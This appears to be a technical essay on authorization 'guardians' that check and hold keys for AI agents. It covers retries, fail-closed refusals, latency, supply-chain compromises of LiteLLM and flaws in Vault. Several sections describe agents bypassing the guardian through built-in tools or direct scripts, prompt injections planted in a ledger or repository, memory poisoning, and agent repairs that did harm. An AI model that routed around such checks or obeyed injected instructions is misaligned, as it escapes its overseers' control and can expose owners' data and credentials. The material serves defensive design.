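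A guardian can avoid both problems by creating one identifier for each saved call and reusing it for every retry. Two intended payments of $40 to the same supplier would then have different identifiers. The agent could still submit the same payment again as a new call, which would get a new identifier. Until the guardian knows the outcome of the first call, it should tell the agent that the outcome is unknown and hold any similar call for a person to review.

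Identifiers don't make every recovery safe. Trofimov and Novikov examined recorded runs in which an agent's code had failed after making some of its changes. They estimate that about 25% of the agent's repairs did harm, with a 95% interval of 16% to 34%. In a third of the harmful repairs in their sample, the agent deleted something or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, rather than duplicating an earlier change. Most cases came from simulated shopping and many from older models, so the rate may not apply to current coding agents. But catching a new mistake requires a fresh policy check, whichever model makes it.

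### Recovering an unfinished action

After a restart, the guardian can work through each opening entry that has no closing entry:

1. It asks the service what happened to the operation with that identifier. If the service returns a final result, the guardian writes the closing entry.
2. If the service has no result but supports identifiers, the guardian sends exactly the same request with the same identifier, after checking that the permission still stands.
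3. If it needs to make a different request instead, it first gets the service to cancel the original and confirm that it can no longer take effect.
4. If the service can do none of this, the guardian marks the outcome as unknown and asks a person to investigate.

The approval stays marked as used throughout. Tong and colleagues follow this rule in AID-Guard, which allows a replacement only once the original can no longer take effect. They tested it in the test mode of Stripe, a payment service. In 30 trials, Stripe cancelled the first payment, refused a later attempt to confirm it, and then completed one replacement. In ten more, they crashed the guardian after Stripe cancelled the payment but before the guardian recorded this. The guardian refused to start a replacement until it had looked up the result.

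Services keep identifiers for only a limited time. The email service Resend keeps them for 24 hours, so a guardian that crashes on Friday evening and restarts on Monday could send an email twice by repeating step 2. The guardian should save the time of the first attempt and, if the service's limit has passed, ask a person before repeating the step.

### Refusing when a check fails

A guardian that fails closed refuses a request when it can't complete a check. CapSeal does this when an outside policy service is unavailable or takes too long to answer. The same rule applies if the approver doesn't respond or the guardian can't write its opening log entry.

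This makes the agent's work depend on every service the guardian consults. Suppose the guardian needs a policy service, a revocation database and a log store, each available 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are available at once 99.7% of the time, and the guardian refuses calls for about two hours a month. Keeping the policy and log on the guardian's own machine removes most of this dependence.

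In Xu's test program, a version that refused invalid permissions handled about as many actions per second as one that let everything through, and it blocked all 100 unauthorised actions. Requiring a saved record of every outcome caused more problems. When Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved, because the program had already sent them but wouldn't mark them as finished without the record. A guardian can make this less likely by reserving disk space for the record before it sends an action.

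Refusals also create pressure to switch the guardian off. A developer who can't publish an urgent fix because the policy service is down may put the publishing token back in an environment variable and may never remove it. Frequent approval requests have a similar effect. Only 47.7% of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully, and one said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

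The guardian can relieve some of this pressure by refusing only the calls that need the unavailable service. If no approver is available, the agent can still run tests and read files. If the policy service is down, the guardian can keep applying a recent signed copy of the policy to low-risk calls for a limited time. The owner can also set up an emergency override in advance that needs a second person, covers one action, expires quickly and is logged. This override will sometimes let a bad call through, but it is probably safer than one a developer improvises, which may expose the key and leave no record.

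### Restarts and floods of requests

A restarted guardian can't use its keys until something unlocks them. If that takes a passphrase and the guardian crashes at 3 a.m., the agent's protected calls fail until someone enters it. Once the keys are unlocked, the guardian should check its log and deal with unfinished actions before it accepts new calls.

After a crash, the guardian may also have lost its list of used nonces. aiAuthZ can keep this list in memory when it runs on a single machine for development, and a crash would erase it. Somebody could then resend a message from just before the crash. The guardian should either save nonces to disk or refuse all messages until any it could have accepted before the crash have expired. With aiAuthZ's 300-second window and clocks that may run 300 seconds fast, that wait can last up to ten minutes.

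An agent stuck in a loop can also overwhelm a guardian that is working normally. Aegis, a guardian that scans tool calls for signs of attack, accepts at most 100 requests a minute from each agent (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026, *AEGIS*). It also limits how much text it extracts from each call, so that one very large call can't keep it busy indefinitely, and treats anything beyond the limit as suspicious.

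aiAuthZ's rate limits ignore refused calls, but each of those still takes processing time and adds a log entry. A guardian therefore needs a second limit that counts every call and applies before the expensive checks. Sub-agents should share their parent's limit, or an agent could get round it by starting more of them. Once an agent exceeds the limit, the guardian can log the excess calls as a single entry with a count, so that they don't fill the disk.

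### How much delay a guardian adds

Published delays range from hundredths of a millisecond to several seconds, largely because they measure different things.

| Guardian | Added delay | What the measurement covers |
|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | At most 0.03 ms per decision | The gateway's own work, without a model call |
| CapSeal, HTTP | 0.149 ms, median | The whole request to a server on the same machine |
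| CapSeal, SSH | 0.208 ms, median | One command over a connection that is already open, so not the login |
| Aegis | 8.3 ms, median | Reading and scanning the call, the policy check, and a local HTTP request to the guardian and back |
| Xu's full version, on Windows | About 91 ms, median | Intent records, outcome records and the action, with files on an external USB drive |
| Airlock | 259 ms, average | The wait for a cloud ledger before each new connection |
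| AID-Guard | 3.9 s, median | Repeated checks, saving each step to disk and recording the outcome |

None of these figures includes the time a person takes to decide. Kodathala says aiAuthZ's time includes two encrypted database writes, but 0.03 milliseconds is probably too short to force either of them to disk. The same paper cites a median of 53 milliseconds for a similar system that looks up its policy in the cloud, so looking up a remote policy can take far longer than applying it.

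Some requests can also take much longer than the average. Aegis took more than 23.1 milliseconds for only 1% of calls. With Xu's full version, the slowest 5% of actions took at least 1.3 seconds longer than the slowest 5% without protection, and the number of actions per second fell to about a seventh. Recovery takes even longer. AID-Guard averaged 10 seconds to recover from a lost reply and 14.5 seconds to establish that an action hadn't happened and close it safely.

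In Kodathala's tests, the model took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds on an ordinary call, much longer than most of these guardians take. Approvals take even longer, with a median decision time of 16 to 39 seconds in Hossain and colleagues' study. Even 16 seconds is as long as nearly 2,000 Aegis checks. The people in the study already had the prompt in front of them, so these times don't include any wait for someone to see it.

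Aegis pauses the agent completely while it waits for a person. It looks for an answer every two seconds and times out after five minutes, so Mara's approval at 10:40 would have come far too late. A longer limit would suit publishing better, as long as the guardian repeats its checks after the wait.

Many organisations can accept such waits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that deployed agents often do work that would take people hours, so a response within minutes is still an improvement. But when an agent is talking to someone, a pause of even a few seconds interrupts the conversation. Its guardian should decide routine calls by fixed rules and let the conversation continue while a person reviews the rest.

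## What a guardian does not prevent

Even a guardian that never crashes and applies every rule correctly does not prevent all harm. The agent may act without going through it, or ask for something harmful that the rules allow. An attacker may also take over the guardian and get the keys of everyone who relies on it.

### Actions that never reach the guardian

Kodathala connected the aiAuthZ gateway to two agent programs and left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools. It did not have to break aiAuthZ to avoid the check, because calls to those tools did not go through the gateway.

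Agents can bypass some guardians. By default, aiAuthZ only returns a verdict and the agent's own software makes the call, so a refusal works only if that software respects it. Aegis modifies the libraries an agent uses to communicate with its model, and Yuan and colleagues say it offers no protection against calls made outside those libraries. If an agent writes a script that contacts a service directly, Aegis may check the command that starts the script, but not the script's own connections.

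Kodathala's simplest remedy is a program that reads the settings of common agent products and reports an error if their built-in tools overlap with the gateway's. It accepted a locked-down installation of OpenClaw and rejected one with overlapping tools. Kodathala advises running it in every automated build, not just at installation, because a later settings change could reintroduce an overlap.

A stronger remedy is to put the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, with no access to the host's files. A built-in tool can still run there, but it can't send anything out without going through the gateway. Kodathala considers keeping every key on the gateway the strongest remedy, because a tool that bypasses the gateway then has no credentials. That protects accounts with outside services, but an agent without a key can still delete local files or upload them to a public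 website. The network restriction is probably the more important of the two for preventing data theft.

Silverlock recommends checking both tool calls and network connections, and building the two checks to fail independently. If a bug lets a request past the tool check, the network rules should still apply to it. The network check is cruder, because it can usually detect where a connection goes but not whether the message inside reads or deletes a record. A remote MCP server also has its own outside connections, which need separate controls.

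These remedies all depend on somebody knowing every route to a protected action. AID-Guard, by Tong and colleagues, requires the operator to list each credential, address, process and network connection that could produce one. Their prototype checks that the system matches the list, but it can't find a route the operator left out.

### The confused deputy

A request that reaches the guardian can still misuse the guardian's authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case of misused authority at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler could write debugging notes to any file the user named. It also kept usage statistics in a system folder, so Tymshare gave it permission to write anywhere in that folder, which also held the company's billing records. A user who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to write the debugging notes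 to that file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

The operating system let the compiler write to the billing file because the compiler had permission to do so. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. It acts for two parties, with some authority from each, and has no way to indicate which authority a particular request should use. Forbidding the name of the billing file would have protected only that file. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

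Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies something and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. The compiler would have a separate capability for the statistics file, so it could no longer use its own authority by mistake to write to a file the user chose.

A guardian acts on behalf of every user and agent it serves. If an agent asks it to attach a file to an email and gives the file's location, a guardian that opens the file with its own permissions might attach something the agent isn't allowed to read. On Linux, the agent can instead open the file itself and pass the open file to the guardian through their socket. The kernel checks the agent's permissions when the agent opens the file, so the guardian needs no rule about file names. The guardian should also choose credentials based on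 the caller's verified identity, not a name the agent supplies.

The agent is also a confused deputy, and it is harder to fix because a language model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from text written by strangers. The 2025 GitHub incident showed this. Capabilities wouldn't necessarily have helped there, because the agent held its permission legitimately.

aiAuthZ's signed messages don't help here either, because the injected instruction runs under the owner's own authority. A narrower scope does. A token for one public repository, for example, would have kept the GitHub agent out of the private ones.

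### How well the rules stopped attacks

The developers of aiAuthZ and Aegis have measured how well their rules stop attacks. Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026) did the same for their own prototype in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, adding one layer of checks at a time. The researchers wrote the policy in all these tests, and in most they also wrote or adapted the attacks.

| Test | Attacks blocked | Harmless actions stopped | Who wrote the attacks |
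|---|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ with 15 models | 44 of 44 attempts | Not measured | Kodathala, from published incidents |
| aiAuthZ on AgentDojo's banking tasks | 7 of 7 calls | One payment | The benchmark's authors |
| aiAuthZ on nine case studies | 9 of 9, but 4 of 9 for a policy without identity | Not measured | Kodathala, from published incidents |
| Aegis | 48 of 48 | 6 of 500 calls (1.2%) | Yuan and colleagues |
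| Controlled Autonomy, generated requests | 823 of 1,093 | 26 of 555 requests (4.7%) | Ali and colleagues |
| Controlled Autonomy on AgentDojo | 523 of 588 | 6 of 97 tasks | The benchmark's authors |

In Kodathala's first test, each model faced each of eight attack scenarios five times, at different randomness settings. Kodathala counted an attempt if the model made the dangerous call at least once in a scenario. Models did so in 44 of the 116 combinations of model and scenario, a total that reflects one model completing only four scenarios. Claude Fable 5 refused every attack. Claude Opus 4.8 refused only half, although it was the most expensive model, at about 20 times the cost per case of the cheapest.

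aiAuthZ blocked all 44 attempts, but the set-up made this almost certain. The caller was always someone other than the owner, and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for the owner. Kodathala says as much, and argues that the useful result is that the outcome no longer depended on the model. In another experiment, Kodathala buried a harmful instruction in a log of increasing length. Three of five models refused it in a short log, but two of those three attempted it in at least one longer one. A fixed rule about who may use a tool gives the same answer however much text surrounds the instruction.

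The banking test used two models and 20 combinations of task and attack for each condition. No attack succeeded against either model even without a defence, so the test could not show whether aiAuthZ reduces successful attacks. The seven calls aiAuthZ blocked included payments, changes to scheduled payments and two password changes. The main rule was a list of known payees, and Kodathala notes that any guardian with the same list would have blocked the same calls. The list also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80% with both models. Asking a person about new payees, as the ASU gateway does, would probably have allowed that payment.

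The nine case studies come from *Agents of Chaos*, in which 20 researchers spent two weeks testing agents with email, files and shell access. A policy that checked arguments but not identity missed five cases. In all five, someone posed as the owner and used a tool the owner needed, and such a policy has to allow the tool for everyone or for nobody. Kodathala rebuilt the other designs in reduced form instead of running the original software, so the comparison shows what identity adds to a policy, not that aiAuthZ is better than a particular product.

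Aegis searches the text of each call for 22 patterns associated with attacks, such as hostile database commands and references to sensitive files. Its perfect score on 48 attacks mainly shows that the patterns catch the kinds of attack they describe, because the attacks fall into largely the same categories as the patterns. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss unfamiliar attacks. A politely worded email that sends a confidential plan to the wrong person might not match any of the patterns.

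The six harmless calls that Aegis stopped were all ordinary database queries with an "or" condition. At that rate, an agent making one call a minute would trigger about six false alarms in an eight-hour day. An agent that mostly queries databases would probably trigger more.

### What each layer added

Ali and colleagues generated 2,000 structured requests, 1,093 of them hostile, and ran them all through six versions of their prototype. The last three versions blocked exactly the same requests.

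| Checks in place | Hostile requests blocked | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Rules about each role's tools and data | 737 (67.4%) | 0 |
| The same, plus a rule that users can reach only their own organisation's data | 790 (72.3%) | 0 |
| A full policy with a risk score | 815 (74.6%) | 26 (4.7%) |
| The full policy, plus checks on credentials, on the software that runs the action, or on both | 823 (75.3%) | 26 (4.7%) |

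One simple rule about organisations contributed more than all the later parts of the policy combined. The full policy blocked 25 more attacks but refused 26 legitimate requests. Results were similar across ten separately generated sets of requests, with the full policy adding 2.3 percentage points on average. A stricter risk limit would have blocked another 92 attacks but refused 77 more legitimate requests, bringing the total refused to nearly one in five legitimate requests.

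The credential and software checks caught only eight more attacks, but all eight used a forged or borrowed credential and otherwise looked legitimate. In the main test, every bad credential came with altered software, so either check could catch the attack. When the researchers separated the two problems and repeated the test on ten sets, the credential check caught 61 of 92 such attacks, the software check caught 58, and together they caught all 92.

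Ali and colleagues make clear that the study's isolation layer ran inside the same process as everything else and created no memory boundary, so the study does not show how much isolation would help.

With every check in place, 58% of attempts to plant false information in an agent's stored memory still succeeded, as did 47% of prompt injections. These rates depend on how the researchers generated the requests, so they don't predict what would happen to a real system. The pattern is plausible, though, because fixed rules stop attacks that can be recognized by who is asking, which tool they want or where the data will go, but miss those that can be recognized only by their content.

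The AgentDojo result is stronger evidence, because Ali and colleagues settled their rules beforehand and other people wrote the attacks. One rule allowed an action to affect only destinations that the user had named or that appeared in the organisation's directory. The other allowed high-risk actions, such as deletions, only if the user's request contained a matching word. The researchers then replayed the calls that the benchmark lists for each attack. This shows what the rules block when an agent obeys an attacker completely, but not how a live agent would respond to a refusal. Another 361 combinations were unsuitable for the test, mostly because the benchmark lists no calls for them.

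The rules again missed attacks that depended on content, such as sending a phishing link to a real colleague or posting a hotel review for the attacker. They also interrupted six ordinary tasks, five of which involved inviting a person whose email address the agent had read on a web page. Letting the agent add such addresses to the directory would prevent those five interruptions, but an attacker could then get an address into the directory by putting it on a web page.

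### Allowed calls that add up to harm

Kodathala also acknowledges that a series of calls can do harm even when each call is allowed, as in Hossain and colleagues' example of the invoices sent to an auditor.

Silverlock's rule that permissions can only shrink during a task is meant for such cases. The worked example is a finance agent that runs every night. It fetches a report from a payment processor, compares the report with two company ledgers and posts a summary to an internal channel. It may also open a support case with the processor. One night, somebody has planted an instruction in a ledger:

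1. The agent asks for the processor's report. The guardian holds the report back while it removes the agent's access to the processor and its support desk, then releases it.
2. The agent reads the ledgers. A note in one of them tells it to attach the full account history to a support case.
3. The agent tries to open the case. It could have done so at the start of the task, but the guardian now refuses. The network rules would also block a direct connection.
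4. The agent posts its summary through a tool that accepts only a status and totals, with no free text, and always posts to the same channel.

The last step matters as much as the refusal because, if the agent could write anything in the summary, it could include the account history, and everyone in the channel could read it. Silverlock notes that data could still leak through a summary format that is too broad, a compromised destination that the policy permits, or a route outside the guardian.

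An agent that discovers a real problem in the report can't open a support case either. Not even a person can restore that permission during the task. Somebody has to authorise a new task, and any protected data moved into it keeps its restrictions. Silverlock acknowledges that broad restrictions will block harmless work. The operator can use those refusals to improve the permissions for later tasks, but Silverlock proposes an architecture and reports no test results, so it isn't clear how much work the architecture would interrupt.

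The design also assumes that each task has one set of permissions. Suppose Alice and Bob share an agent, and only Alice may see revenue figures. If the agent answers Bob using a document it read for Alice, it leaks the figures. If it uses only what both may see, it becomes less useful to Alice. Silverlock suggests labelling every document and answer with the permissions needed to see it, and checking those labels before each reply. But the labels would have to stay attached when the model rewrites the text, and Silverlock doesn't believe anyone can yet build this from end to end.

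### LiteLLM's compromised releases

A guardian brings together keys that would otherwise be scattered across many machines. This makes them easier to protect, but a single break-in can expose them all. Kodathala says aiAuthZ's protection ends if an attacker fully controls the gateway's machine.

Such an attack can begin outside the guardian. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives programs one interface to more than 100 language models. Its operators typically store their API keys for those models in it. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, and sent what it found to the attackers.

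Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the attack to the system that built LiteLLM's releases. That system used the security scanner Trivy without pinning it to a specific version, so it picked up a compromised copy. The scanner ran in the same environment as the publishing step, which gave it access to the long-lived publishing credentials stored there in environment variables.

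PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. It says they were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, while LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI runs the registry, so its figures are probably better. Many downloads come from automated builds, so the number of victims is likely much smaller. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because its components were pinned to specific versions.

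A second attack followed in October, when LiteLLM's release system published another malicious version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to an internal key that LiteLLM had put in a public repository by mistake in May. It was the master key to a tool the company used to run AI agents. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that LiteLLM noticed the mistake and removed the file but didn't revoke the key. In October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and take a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories.

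The malicious version was on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz put its downloads at about 49,000. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials.

After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted short-lived publishing tokens, which PyPI recommends because a thief has to use them immediately. They offer less protection against someone who controls the release system, since that system can request a new token at any time. PyPI also suggests requiring a person to approve each release, the same safeguard a guardian applies to an agent's request to publish.

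Operators can also leave a sound gateway unsecured. For *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), researchers at Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no authentication. The researchers also found flaws that could give an attacker full control of the machine running the gateway.

### Flaws in Vault and Conjur

Products designed mainly to protect secrets have had serious flaws too. In 2025 the security company Cyata disclosed 14 flaws in HashiCorp's Vault and CyberArk's Conjur, which many organisations use to store keys. Nine were in Vault. According to Computer Weekly (2025), one of these was the first flaw reported in Vault's ten-year history that let an attacker run code on the server remotely.

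HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2025-14* (2025) explains that an attacker needed a privileged operator's access to exploit that flaw, which affected every version of Vault from 0.8.0 to 1.20.0. The fix disabled an optional audit log feature by default, so part of the code for one duty, audit logging, had weakened the protection of the whole program.

Two of Conjur's five flaws had a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium warned that an attacker could combine the flaws to run code on the server without a password or token. Beardmore (2025) says in *Addressing recent vulnerabilities and our commitment to security* that CyberArk had released fixes and knew of no attacks using the flaws.

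A flaw of this kind is more dangerous in a guardian than in most programs, because the attacker also gets the keys to other systems. But both of the actual LiteLLM thefts came through its releases. An operator who worries only about bugs in the guardian's own code may overlook compromised releases, which are the more likely route.

### Limiting the damage

The simplest precaution is to leave features out. OpenSSH's privileged monitor has 900 lines of code. A guardian that also routes traffic to dozens of model providers, tracks spending and loads plug-ins has far more code, and a bug in any part of it may expose the keys.

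The guardian's outside libraries need the same care. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the exact version and digest of every package so that an installer rejects anything else. It also suggests waiting a few days before installing a new release. All three malicious versions of LiteLLM disappeared from PyPI within about three hours, so a three-day wait would have kept them out. The wait would also delay a fix for a flaw like the one in Vault, so PyPI advises operators to handle security updates separately. Running the guardian in a confidential virtual machine wouldn't help against a malicious release, because the machine would protect the malicious software too.

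An operator can also divide the guardian's duties among several processes. One could read incoming requests without holding any keys. A second could apply the policy and sign permissions. A third could hold the keys and use them only with a permission signed by the second process and, for risky calls, by the approver's own device. A fourth could keep the log, accepting new entries but having no command to change old ones. An attacker who took over the process that reads requests could then submit false ones but couldn't approve them.

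Each process then needs its own signing key. In AID-Guard, someone who stole the key that confirms a person's presence could fake that confirmation but couldn't forge the user's original approval. An attacker who controlled AID-Guard's gateway or its database would still defeat its main guarantees. A company can limit the damage further by giving each team its own guardian, though it then has more guardians to update.

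Threshold signing goes further by making sure that no single machine has a complete signing key. It divides the key into shares, for instance three, of which any two are enough to sign. The simplest way to make the shares uses a straight line, because two points determine a line and one point doesn't. Suppose the key is 11. Its owner chooses a random slope, here 5, and gives each machine one point on the line y = 11 + 5x, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17:

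- Machine 1 gets 11 + 5 = 16.
- Machine 2 gets 11 + 10 = 21, which leaves 4.
- Machine 3 gets 11 + 15 = 26, which leaves 9.

Any two machines could work out the line from their points and find the key, which is the line's value where x is zero. One machine's point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could lead to any of the 17 possible keys. Real systems use far larger numbers and never reassemble the key. Each machine uses its share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into a normal signature that anyone can check with the public key.

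Threshold signing helps only if each machine checks the request for itself. If the others sign whatever the first machine sends them, an attacker needs to control only that one. The machines also shouldn't install updates at the same time, or one malicious release could expose every share of the key. Threshold signing can't protect API keys, because the service has to receive the whole key.

If an attacker does get into the guardian, the owner has to replace every key it held. LiteLLM told affected users to treat all credentials on their machines as stolen. Speed matters, given how soon the October attacker began trying stolen credentials. Suppose a guardian holds 200 keys and a person needs five minutes to replace each one. The work would take almost 17 hours, by which time the attacker could have used most of them. The owner should therefore automate as much as possible and rehearse the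 whole procedure:

1. Disconnect the guardian and save a copy of its disk and log for investigators.
2. Revoke its keys at the services that issued them, starting with those that can publish software, move money or create more keys.
3. Install a version of the guardian known to be clean on a new machine, and give it new keys.
4. Compare each service's own records with the guardian's log to find actions that the log doesn't contain.

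The owner needs a list of the keys and who can revoke each one, stored outside the guardian. A rehearsal with a few real keys will show whether the list is complete and which programs stop working when a key changes. The rehearsal should end by trying each old key to confirm that the service rejects it. LiteLLM's exposed key still worked five months after the company removed the file.
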